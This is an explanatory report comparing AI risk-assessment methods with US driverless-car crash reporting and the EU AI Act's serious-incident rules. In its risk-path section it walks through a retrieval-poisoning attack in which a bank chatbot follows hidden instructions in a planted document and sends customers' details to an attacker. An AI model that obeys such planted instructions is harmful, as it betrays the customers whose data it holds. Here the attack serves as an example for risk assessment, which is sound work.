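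They propose replacing broad questions with 64 observable factors in seven categories. To estimate how likely the bank's chatbot is to treat some customers unfairly, an assessor would check whether anyone has tested it for bias, whether this is a new kind of use, how varied the customers are and how often similar problems have occurred. Separate factors cover impact, such as the number of people affected and how hard the damage would be to repair. The assessor then adds up the factors.

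This would probably make assessments more consistent and give an auditor something to check. But someone still has to judge which factors to include, how much each one counts and what total is too high. Adding the scores also lets good ones offset a terrible one, so a chatbot with excellent documentation and a stable supplier could get a moderate total even if nobody had tested it in Spanish.

Murphy and Matthews's case for urgency is weaker. They cite a 2025 executive order that requires AI to be free from ideological bias, but that order concerns the output of models, not bias in a manager's risk score. They also cite costly failures, including Zillow's $304 million loss from an algorithm that overvalued houses. The loss shows that Zillow misjudged a risk, but not that a more structured scoring method would have caught it.

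### Probabilistic risk assessment

Engineers in nuclear power and aerospace use a more ambitious method of quantifying risk, called probabilistic risk assessment. They break a possible disaster into steps, estimate the probability of each step and combine the results. The strictest requirement in aviation is a probability of catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight hour.

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) apply probabilistic risk assessment to general-purpose AI. They object that NIST's framework and the ISO/IEC standards defer to the priorities of model providers and do not quantify risk. Their procedure produces a report card of estimated risk levels, which managers or regulators can use alongside other evidence.

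The method needs changes to work on AI models. An engineer assessing a power grid can look up how often a transformer fails, but a neural network has no parts with known failure rates, and its behaviour can change with each new version. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore aim to assess many risks roughly rather than a few precisely.

Wisakanto and colleagues' hazard taxonomy has four main categories. Capabilities are what the system can do, and domain knowledge is what it knows that could be dangerous. Affordances are the access and surroundings that let it act, such as a connection to customers' accounts. Impact domains are the areas harmed. PRA for AI's *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification* lists 18 impact domains, six each for individuals, society and the biosphere. One covers individuals' psychology, where an assessor can record dependence on chatbots, which MIT's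 survey scale had no place for. More oddly, the taxonomy gives the destabilisation of financial markets as an example under individuals' economic opportunities, not under society.

The taxonomy narrows in five levels from these categories to single hazards. The lowest level contains only examples, and assessors have to add hazards that fit the system in front of them. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest three ways to find them:

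- Take one aspect of the system, imagine it at the highest plausible level and hold everything else fixed. What could the bank's chatbot do if it had full access to accounts?
- Look for harm from success as well as from failure. A chatbot that misquotes a fee has failed, but one that is very good at selling people loans they can't afford has succeeded at something harmful. Wisakanto and colleagues expect this kind of hazard to do more damage, and it is harder to test for.
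- Combine aspects in pairs, because knowledge of security flaws is more dangerous in a system that also has access to a network.

### From hazard to harm

For each hazard, the assessor traces a path with six elements. One of Wisakanto and colleagues' examples is an attack on a system that looks up documents before it answers. Applied to the bank's chatbot, the path would be:

1. Source: the chatbot can add outside documents to its library.
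2. Initial hazard: an attacker can plant a document containing hidden instructions.
3. Intermediate step: the system accepts the document and stores it.
4. Propagation: the chatbot retrieves the document while answering a customer and follows the instructions.
5. Final hazard: it sends customers' details to the attacker.
6. Impact: those customers lose their privacy.

An assessor can also work backwards from stolen customer data, asking what would have to happen first. Working in both directions helps the assessor find paths they would miss by using only one.

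The assessor then places likelihood and severity in broad bands, often an order of magnitude wide, using tables with reference examples for each level. Suppose the bank estimates a 1% to 10% chance that an attacker plants a document in a given year, a 1% to 10% chance that the chatbot then follows the document's instructions, and a 10% to 100% chance that the bank's filters then fail to stop the leak. Multiplying the three gives a yearly probability of a leak between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100. If a leak would cost between $1 million and $10 million, the expected loss is between $10 and $100,000 a year.

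Unlike the scores on a five-by-five grid, these are real quantities, so multiplying them makes sense. If each of the 600 wrong answers about fees costs a customer $15, they cost $9,000 a year, but the range for the leak is so wide that the bank can't tell whether it is a bigger or smaller risk than that. The bank does learn where to look next, because testing the filters would narrow one of the bands and might settle the comparison.

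### How small harms grow

The propagation step uses what Wisakanto and colleagues call operators, which describe how a risk spreads or changes as it moves through society. Two of them are especially useful for harms that do not stem from a single dramatic event.

Accrual means that small harms add up to a large one, which becomes more likely as more people use the system. With the fee errors, for example, no customer loses more than $15, but the total loss grows with every conversation.

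Correlation means that the same fault appears in many organisations because they use similar models. Suppose ten banks each have a 1% chance of a serious chatbot failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten banks have one that year is 0.01¹⁰, or 1 in 10²⁰. If the banks share a model and a fault in it always affects all of them, the chance is 1%. The expected number of failures is 0.1 in both cases, so assessing each bank on its own would show no difference.

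Operators can also combine. In Wisakanto and colleagues' example, a diagnostic system is biased against one group of patients. Its errors accumulate as doctors keep using it, and they spread by correlation when other healthcare providers adopt similar models.

Quantifying an operator is the hard part. Wisakanto and colleagues describe three levels of rigour: a validated model, structured expert judgement supported by whatever evidence exists, or a description with no numbers. They say expert judgement is the most common for the steps that run through society. Their estimates therefore depend most heavily on opinion for the harms that the operators are meant to capture.

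Even so, the method improves on a single score. Assessors must record their evidence and reasoning for each important step, so two people who reach different totals can find where they disagree. But a path that nobody thought of adds nothing to the total, which makes the system look safer than it is.

### The UK government's toolkit

The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (September 2026) uses a simpler method. It is for public-sector teams that build, buy or run AI. They answer questions in nine categories, including fairness, security and the ability to challenge a decision, and then multiply a likelihood score by an impact score.

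| Score | Likelihood | Financial loss to the organisation | Cost to citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 5% | Under £10,000 | Under £1,000 |
| 2 | 5% to 20% | £10,000 to £50,000 | £1,000 to £5,000 |
| 3 | 20% to 50% | £50,000 to £200,000 | £5,000 to £20,000 |
| 4 | 50% to 80% | £200,000 to £1 million | £20,000 to £100,000 |
| 5 | Over 80% | Over £1 million | Over £100,000 |

Published bands are an advantage over NIST's framework, which has none, but they leave gaps. The likelihood scale has no time period, so it doesn't distinguish a 5% chance per week from a 5% chance over a system's lifetime. The guidance also doesn't specify whether "cost to citizens" means the cost to each citizen or to all of them, so the score depends on the unit, as it did for the CV-screening tool. With 600 errors a year at £15 each and a likelihood of 5, the risk scores 5 if the cost is counted per person and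 15 if it is counted as the £9,000 total.

The top level, "catastrophic", begins at a loss of £1 million, whereas in MIT's expert survey the word meant at least $100 billion. A low threshold is reasonable for a single government project, but it makes scores from the two not comparable. A more serious problem is that the impact table has no entry for injury or death, although risks to people are one of the nine categories. For effects such as social isolation or lost public trust, teams consult experts and choose a "sensible" score.

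Departments also choose how much risk they will accept, on a scale from "averse" to "eager". One suggested treatment is to warn users that they rely on the system's output at their own risk. The toolkit classes this as transferring the risk, but users may be the people least able to spot a mistake.

### Who has to be told

None of these documents creates a duty to report to a regulator. NIST asks organisations to tell affected communities and others involved with the system about incidents and errors. The UK government encourages departments to keep a central log of AI risks and share it with two central teams. A probabilistic assessment goes to whoever commissioned it. The bank could misquote fees to 600 customers a year, document every case and follow NIST's framework in full without telling any authority. Even *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*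 (2026), the October federal guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA on AI agents that act without authorisation, makes notifying the government voluntary.

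## Crash reporting for driverless cars in the United States

Since 2021, the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies that run driverless cars in the United States to report their crashes under *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021). NHTSA sets safety standards for vehicles and can order a recall when it finds a dangerous defect. It issued the order to find such defects sooner.

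The order applies only to the companies it names. The first list had 108, including carmakers, ride-hailing firms and software companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The list now has 106. Drivers and car dealers have no duty to report.

The order covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system, such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, does all the driving under certain conditions. A system still counts as automated when it is being tested with a safety driver on board. Driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot or Ford's BlueCruise, steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road.

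### What sets off a report

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current version, applies to crashes on public roads in which the driving system was on at any point during the crash or the 30 seconds before it. A crash still counts if the system hands control back to the driver two seconds before impact. Whether the company has to report the crash, and how soon, depends on the outcome.

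| Outcome of the crash | Driverless system | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital for treatment | 5 days | 5 days |
| An airbag inflates | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle needs towing | 5 days | No report |
| Property damage above $1,000 | 15th of next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the car hit something or was the only vehicle in the crash | 15th of next month | No report |
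| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the car | No report | No report |

Outcomes that require a report within five days count no matter which vehicle they happen to. A robotaxi can also be involved in a crash without touching anything. For example, if it brakes suddenly and the car behind swerves into a cyclist, the robotaxi's operator has to report the crash.

The five days start when the company receives notice of the crash, which can come from the car's sensors, a customer's complaint, a lawsuit or a news story. The company has to report within that time even if it hasn't verified the account. If it later learns something important, it has to send an update by the 15th of the following month.

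### What changed in 2025

Companies originally had only one day to report a serious crash and had to update the report after ten days (Buchalter, *NHTSA's Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies*, 2023). A 2023 amendment added a five-day deadline for less serious crashes (Walters and Watkins, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*, 2023).

The third amendment, in force since June 16, 2025, removed the one-day deadline. It also introduced the $1,000 threshold and ended the requirement to report driver-assistance crashes in which the only qualifying outcome was a tow. Companies no longer have to file a monthly form when they have nothing to report. NHTSA estimates that the paperwork now takes companies 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319.

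In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, Consumer Reports welcomed the decision to keep the order but objected that the new version drops some reports and does little about companies that underreport. Losing the tow-only reports seems worse than the slower deadline. A defect investigation takes months anyway, but NHTSA may now never learn about a car that hits a barrier hard enough to need towing if no airbag inflates.

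The order hasn't changed since. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice from May, answers public comments and keeps the current text. The agency plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. Unless it does so, the duty to report will end in April 2028, three years after the amendment.

### Why driverless cars face a stricter test

NHTSA sets a lower crash-reporting threshold for driverless systems because they do all the driving, with no human driver to correct their mistakes. A minor scrape may therefore reveal a fault in the system.

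A robotaxi company owns or runs its fleet and has sensors on every car, but most cars with driver assistance belong to private owners, and some can't send crash data to the manufacturer. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a carmaker may not learn of a crash unless the owner contacts it, and the owner may not mention that the system was on. A carmaker with good data links can therefore report more crashes than a competitor whose cars are no safer.

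NHTSA expects about 5,425 initial reports a year on driverless systems and 3,704 on driver assistance, even though driver assistance is in millions of cars. The difference mostly reflects different reporting thresholds, so it is weak evidence of which technology is safer.

### From crash counts to crash rates

The public database also contains many duplicates and trivial events. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) analysed the reports on highly automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. Removing duplicates cut 1,692 records to 977 incidents. The researchers then reduced these to 736 by excluding incidents that happened off public roads, with the automation switched off, or without a real crash, such as a car running over small debris.

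They read each crash description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, or 22%. This involved judgement, but it made the comparison with human drivers fairer, because people often don't report minor crashes.

Of those 159 crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, and 41 involved driverless cars from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles, so its rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles. Cruise would have needed to drive 32 million miles to match that rate. The order doesn't require companies to report mileage, and Cruise didn't publish enough data to calculate its rate.

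Human drivers in the same cities had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and slightly higher than the human rate in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little.

Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, partly because nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty. None of the crashes was fatal, but this is weak evidence about deaths. Over 50 million miles, human drivers would be involved in about 1.1 fatal crashes on average, and would have a one-in-three chance of being involved in none.

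*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), published in Fortune, reports Waymo's own analysis of 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. Waymo calculates that its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. Waymo raised the human rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would still be about 74%.

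Waymo has an interest in the result, but it publishes the identification numbers of the crash reports it used, so outsiders can check its selection. The IIHS study also supports Waymo's general conclusion, though both studies use Waymo's mileage figures. Neither study covers other companies' cars. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, argues in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the federal data aren't good enough for continuous monitoring if driverless fleets expand.

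### Failures without a crash

Both studies compare driving on ordinary streets and leave out freeways. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Sataua reports that Waymo says no collisions or injuries resulted. If so, Waymo didn't have to report the events under the federal order, and they wouldn't affect its crash rate.

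Driverless cars can also do harm without crashing. If a robotaxi delays an ambulance, the patient could die. In July 2026, the head of NHTSA told companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026).

NHTSA learns of such cases from complaints, the news and other sources. In its May notice, the agency rejected requests to add near misses to the order, citing the extra work for companies. This concern is reasonable if "near miss" includes every sudden stop, but a narrower trigger, such as a driverless car blocking an emergency vehicle, would produce far fewer reports.

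### Investigations and recalls

NHTSA uses the reports mainly to decide what to investigate. In October 2024, it opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system, after four reports under the order described crashes in poor visibility, such as fog or sun glare. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. The investigation covered about 2.4 million cars.

Minor crashes can also reveal a defect. In May 2025, Waymo recalled about 1,200 robotaxis over software that had let cars hit gates, chains and similar barriers at low speed, injuring nobody. The current order would still cover these collisions, even if the damage was below $1,000, because the robotaxi hit an object. Walters and Watkins note that NHTSA had used the crash report data to encourage several voluntary recalls by 2023.

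NHTSA also uses complaints and police reports, so it is often hard to tell how much the order contributed to an investigation. In September 2026, the agency began investigating comma.ai, whose openpilot software adds driver assistance to existing cars, over five crashes into stopped vehicles. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the crashes killed three people and injured 11. The order names comma.ai, but the company may be slow to learn of a crash in a car it neither built nor operates.

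The public sees less than NHTSA does because companies can ask the agency to keep three items confidential: the version of the system, whether the car was operating within the conditions it was designed for, and the description of the crash. Teoh and colleagues found redactions in nearly all the descriptions they read, and some companies had blacked out the whole text. Hill and Parkinson (2026) had the same problem in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. The public can learn that a system was on in a fatal crash, but not necessarily what it did.

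### How Cruise reported its October 2023 crash

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the next morning. In a video call with NHTSA that day, they tried to show footage of the crash but did not mention the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, later found that connection problems had probably kept regulators from seeing the video properly. Cruise filed its one-day report on time, but neither that report nor the ten-day update mentioned the dragging.

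The omission hid the part of the crash NHTSA most needed to know about. A human driver had caused the first impact, but Cruise's software then moved the car while a person was underneath it. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision.

Three authorities penalised Cruise for what it had left out:

- NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty in September 2024. It also made Cruise report its fleet size and mileage, which the standing order doesn't require.
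- Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine in November 2024 and admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. The agreement let it avoid prosecution if it kept to the terms.
- California's Public Utilities Commission fined it $112,500.

The current order lists penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. At that rate, penalties for a single missing report would take nearly 14 years to reach the maximum.

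The fines were small for a company on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. Losing permission to operate probably hurt Cruise far more. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023, partly because of the withheld information, and within days the company stopped driverless operations nationwide. General Motors ended its funding for the robotaxi business in December 2024.

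The order's trigger worked for this crash, since NHTSA heard about it within a day, but the report was misleading. In 2026, NHTSA declined to require independent verification of reports because verification would delay them. NHTSA could avoid the delay by accepting the first report unverified and requiring the car's video soon afterwards for any crash that injures someone.

### Why the trigger works for crashes

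A crash usually happens at a known time and place and leaves physical evidence. The company running a robotaxi is easy to identify, and the car's sensors record the impact. Checking whether a crash meets a reporting threshold, such as an inflated airbag, also takes little judgement, while applying the word "serious" in the OECD's definition takes much more.

The order works less well for driver assistance, where the company required to report a crash may not know it happened. Many other AI products have the same problem. A company that sells a language model to a thousand businesses won't see most of the mistakes the model makes in their products. Even if someone counted the mistakes, a regulator would need to know how often the businesses had used the model, just as it needs mileage to interpret crash reports.

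NHTSA's approach would be easier to apply to an AI agent that deletes a customer's database than to psychological harm, such as growing dependence on a chatbot. The customer would notice the loss, investigators could use logs to identify the agent that caused it, and a regulator could set the reporting threshold by the number of records lost or the hours of service interrupted. Psychological harm often involves no single event to report, and it has no equivalent of an airbag deployment to serve as a threshold.

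## The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems

NHTSA's order covers one kind of product, but the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has a single reporting duty for systems as different as CV-screening tools, exam-marking software and lifts. The duty applies only to "high-risk" systems, so a provider can't tell whether it has to report an event until it knows how the Act classifies its system.

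The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, including harmful manipulation. High-risk systems are legal but face the strictest requirements. For most other systems, the Act either requires only that people be told they are dealing with AI or imposes no special duties.

### How a system becomes high-risk

One way an AI system can qualify as high-risk is through a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. This classification depends on the system's use rather than its underlying technology, so a language model is high-risk when it ranks job applicants but not when it suggests recipes.

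A system in one of these areas can avoid being classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow clerical task. Software that copies details from CVs into a standard form might qualify for this exception, but a tool that ranks the applicants would not, because the exception never covers profiling of individuals. The provider makes this judgement itself, but it must enter the system in an EU database and write down its reasons, which a regulator can ask to see.

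The other route is through product safety law. An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift or a toy, and the product needs an independent check before sale. An AI system that is itself such a product also qualifies. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, clarified that a safety component must either be intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or endanger people or property if it fails. In a lift, software that stops the doors closing on a passenger is a safety component, but software that shortens waiting times is not, unless a fault in it could hurt someone.

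The Act leaves cars, aircraft and marine equipment almost entirely to their own safety laws. If a driverless taxi in Madrid ran over a pedestrian, the Act would not require its provider to report the crash. The 2026 amendment moved industrial machinery into the same group, but the Commission must write equivalent requirements for machinery, including monitoring and reporting, that apply by August 2028.

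Other cases are harder to classify, and the Commission published draft guidelines on classification in May 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

### What providers and deployers have to do

| Duty | Who has it | When | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Provider | Before sale and for as long as the system is in use | The regulator, if it asks |
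| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Some deployers | Before first use, with updates | The regulator |
| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | Provider, with data from deployers | Throughout the system's life | The regulator, if it asks |
| Reporting serious incidents (Article 73) | Provider, with help from the deployer | Within 2, 10 or 15 days | The regulator |

Article 9 requires the provider to apply a version of ISO's assessment cycle to foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in both normal use and foreseeable misuse. The provider must also test the system against thresholds it set beforehand and consider its effects on children and other vulnerable groups. The remaining risk must be "acceptable", a term the Act doesn't define. The provider of a CV-screening tool would therefore choose its own limit on wrongful rejections, much as it could under NIST's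 voluntary framework, but would have to justify that limit to a regulator who asked.

Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or by giving users technical information. For example, a company that sells shift-management software can test whether the software treats workers unfairly. The assessment excludes the unemployment that might follow if thousands of employers replaced their managers with the software, because the company can't prevent that through design.

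Under Article 27, some deployers must assess how a high-risk system could affect people's rights before they first use it. They must describe how they will use the system and how often, whom it could affect, what harm those people could suffer, and how staff will oversee it. They must also plan what to do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score credit applicants or to price life and health insurance. It does not cover AI systems used in critical infrastructure.

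A city council using a CV-screening tool would have to carry out this assessment, but a supermarket chain would not, even if it rejected ten times as many applicants. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is taking comments on a draft template until 15 January 2027. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it and send their results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks products on sale.

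Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after sale. Of the Act's rules, this comes closest to producing the regular data a regulator would need to notice a slowly growing harm. But the provider keeps the data unless a regulator asks for them or the provider finds a serious incident. The original Act provided for a compulsory template for monitoring plans, which the European Union replaced in 2026 with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. This gives providers flexibility but may make their data hard for regulators to compare. For example, one company might track its hiring tool's rejections by sex while another tracks only downtime.

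### The four limbs of "serious incident"

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of four types of harm. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) keeps the original definition. The deadlines for reporting serious incidents come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*.

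| Limb | Harm | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | A person's death | 10 days |
| (a) | Serious harm to a person's health | 15 days |
| (b) | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| (c) | Breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |
| (d) | Serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days |

The two-day deadline also applies to a "widespread infringement", which is broadly a breach of EU law that harms the shared interests of people in several member states. All the deadlines are maximums, and the provider must report immediately once it has established that its system caused the harm or is reasonably likely to have caused it. After a death, the provider must report as soon as it suspects that its system was the cause. It may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

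The harms listed in the Act's definition of a serious incident resemble those in the OECD's, but they leave out harm to communities. An AI system that set two neighbourhoods against each other would not cause a reportable incident unless it also caused one of the listed harms. Near misses don't count either, because the harm must have happened.

The Act doesn't define "incident" itself. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, released in September 2025, describes it as an unplanned deviation in how a system performs, such as a misclassification or a significant drop in accuracy. Read literally, this would exclude a system that does harm while working exactly as its provider intended. The Commission evidently doesn't read it that way, since one of its examples of a serious incident is a lending model that keeps rejecting people from minority neighbourhoods because it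 uses applicants' postcodes.

### How the Commission interprets the limbs

To decide whether a system "directly or indirectly" led to harm, the Commission asks whether the harm would probably have happened without the incident. Harm can count as indirect even when it results from a human decision based on the system's output. For example, software that misreads a scan indirectly harms the patient if a doctor relies on it and gives the wrong treatment. A mistaken credit score also causes indirect harm if it leads a bank to refuse a loan. The Commission excludes harm caused by users' unexpected errors, but a provider remains responsible for misuse it could reasonably have foreseen.

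Serious harm to health includes life-threatening illness, a stay in hospital, and temporary or permanent impairment of a body function. The European Commission adapted this list from its guidance on medical devices. A broken arm would probably qualify, even if the patient went home the same day. Psychological illness counts if it keeps someone from significant activities, including day-to-day functioning. A doctor examining a patient could apply this test, but an AI provider will rarely have a diagnosis.

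The fundamental rights category is the only one without the word "serious", so, read literally, it would require a report of even a single act of unlawful discrimination. The Commission rejects that reading and would require reports only of breaches that "significantly interfere" with rights "on a large scale". Its examples are a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of ethnicity or gender, a credit scoring system that excludes people with names from a certain region, and a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people from different ethnic backgrounds.

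Suppose police in Europe had arrested Robert Williams after a false match by a system covered by the Act. The match would count as an indirect cause, because the police would probably not have arrested him without it. But under the draft, one wrongful arrest might not be reportable, however badly it affected him, unless the provider knew that the software often made similar mistakes.

The words "on a large scale" in the Commission's draft are not in the Act. The legislators wrote "serious" into the other three parts of the definition and could have written it into this one. The Commission sensibly wants to spare authorities reports that need no action, but if a court has to rule on the wording, it may well find that the draft leaves out incidents the legislators meant to include.

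The Commission considers a disruption to infrastructure "irreversible" if, for example, it destroys equipment that is hard to replace, contaminates water or wipes out records that nobody can reconstruct. A temporary blackout alone would not qualify. The company may not know within two days whether the damage is lasting, so the Commission wants an initial report in doubtful cases.

Damage to property is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose. Under the draft, the damage should also exceed 5% of the purchase price, which is €1,000 for a €20,000 machine and €20,000 for a €400,000 house.

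### Industries that already report elsewhere

Many providers will never have to apply all four parts of the definition of a serious incident, because other reporting laws take precedence over Article 73. The table follows the European Commission's draft, except for machinery, which the 2026 amendment has since moved.

| System | What its provider reports under Article 73 |
|---|---|
| AI in medical devices | Fundamental rights breaches only |
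| AI that helps run power, water, gas or road traffic | Fundamental rights breaches only |
| Credit scoring by a bank that already reports under EU finance rules | Fundamental rights breaches only |
| AI safety components in lifts and toys | All four limbs, possibly alongside a report under product law |
| AI in industrial machinery | Nothing directly; equivalent rules are due by August 2028 |
| AI in cars, aircraft and marine equipment | Nothing |

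These exceptions avoid duplicate paperwork, but they also exclude some of the most obvious incidents from reporting under the Act. An AI system that reads medical scans is usually a medical device, so its provider would report a patient's injury under medical device law instead. The Act sets its shortest reporting deadline for infrastructure failures, yet under the draft, providers of AI used to run infrastructure need only report violations of fundamental rights. An earlier passage in the draft also says that some of these failures should count as serious incidents under the Act. The Commission needs to choose between the two statements.

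For example, a system might decide which areas lose power during a shortage. If it uses a stand-in for household income and keeps cutting off poorer districts, it violates their residents' right to equal treatment. The electricity company might not notice, because the system is still preventing a wider blackout.

### From detection to report

In a hypothetical case, an Irish company puts a CV-screening tool on the market in January 2028. A Spanish supermarket chain uses it to screen 20,000 men and 20,000 women with similar qualifications. The tool shortlists 6,000 of the men but only 3,600 of the women, because it has learned to give lower scores to applicants with career breaks.

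1. On Monday 6 March, an analyst at the supermarket compares the two rates and finds the gap. No applicant has complained.
2. The supermarket must immediately tell the provider, and then any importer or distributor and the regulator. The Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours, so the provider hears by 7 March. If the provider doesn't answer within a further 24 hours, the supermarket takes over its duties.
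3. The provider checks whether the tool caused the gap. It could retrain the tool overnight, but changing software or logs in a way that could obscure the cause is unlawful until it has told the regulator.
4. The provider classifies the event. Nobody died and no infrastructure failed, but EU law forbids sex discrimination in hiring, and 2,400 fewer women than men reached the shortlist. This fits the fundamental rights limb even on the Commission's narrow reading.
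5. It reports to the Spanish regulator by 21 March, 15 days after the supermarket became aware. The Act counts from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware, so the provider might argue for 22 March.
6. The regulator has seven days to take appropriate measures, which could include ordering the tool off the market. It must also tell the national bodies that protect fundamental rights, and the Commission.

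If employers in Portugal and France also use the tool, with the same results, the event is probably a widespread infringement, and the deadline moves from 21 March to 8 March. The provider would have at most two days to discover that the problem crosses borders. In practice, it would have to send a short first report and investigate afterwards.

The outcome also depends on who examines the figures. An employer with 30 male and 30 female applicants might shortlist nine men and five women, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Only the provider could combine the figures from hundreds of small employers and find a pattern. The draft doesn't specify whether "large scale" refers to one employer or to all of them. The same problem of units arises when an organisation scores risks on a grid.

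If the tool had instead made 2,400 mistakes at random, affecting men and women equally, the harm to each applicant would be the same, but none of the four criteria would clearly apply. Losing a chance at a job is not in itself damage to health or property, and a random error isn't discrimination.

The one exception is that a provider will usually report to the Commission's AI Office instead of a national regulator if it or a related company developed the general-purpose model its system is built on.

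### When the duty begins

Under the original Act, the rules on listed uses were to apply from 2 August 2026 and those on safety components a year later. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The delay covers the rules on classification, risk management and the rights assessment.

It does not mention Article 73, which is in a different chapter, so the reporting duty has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the date that artificialintelligenceact.eu still gives. But the duty almost certainly has no practical effect yet, because Article 73 binds providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, also treats incident reporting as part of the postponed regime.

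Article 111 exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the postponed rules begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems on sale today are therefore outside the Act's high-risk rules, including Article 73, and will stay outside them if their design is not changed. This exemption is a strong answer to the objection that a separate start date for Article 73 must have been meant to have some effect. Systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption on 2 August 2030.

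The exemption covers a type and model of system, so it extends to copies sold later. A provider that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 could keep selling it to new customers for years without having to report a serious incident. A competitor that launched an equivalent tool in January 2028 would have to report from the first day. Most AI products change often, which should limit the effect, but providers will have a reason to call each update minor.

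The guidance, which the Act required by 2 August 2025, is also late. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) invited comments on the draft until 7 November 2025, and Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026. The Commission doesn't appear to have published one by early December 2026. The draft needs more work. Several of its lists end in empty brackets, and one sentence about when to contact the bodies that certify products breaks off after a colon.

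### Whether the terms are too vague

DLA Piper (2025) notes that many terms in the definition are undefined or vague, and that industry has criticised them for making it hard to build a reporting procedure. The provider is the first to decide whether an event is serious, so a company that fears bad publicity can read an unclear term narrowly and wait, while a cautious competitor reports the same kind of event and looks less safe.

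There is a good case for open wording, though. A law that covers exam marking, asylum decisions and lifts can't rely on one physical sign such as an inflated airbag, and a list of specific events would miss harms that nobody had foreseen. Companies could also aim to stay just below a fixed numerical threshold.

"Serious harm to health" seems workable, because manufacturers of medical devices have long applied similar tests, but the complaint seems right about "large scale", since a provider can't tell whether it means 50 people or 50,000. The Commission could keep the Act's open definition and add a presumption, for instance that any discrimination affecting more than 100 people across all of a system's users is reportable. Providers would then know the minimum they must report, and regulators could still ask about smaller cases.

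### Whether the delay was justified

The European Union said it delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards that show companies how to comply weren't ready and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. Forkast reports that only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated theirs by June 2026. If the rules had applied on time, many companies would have had to guess what "acceptable" risk meant because they had no regulator to ask.

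BEUC, which represents consumer groups, criticised the agreement for weakening key protections, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. The industry associations CCIA and DIGITALEUROPE called the agreement a missed opportunity to simplify the rules further.
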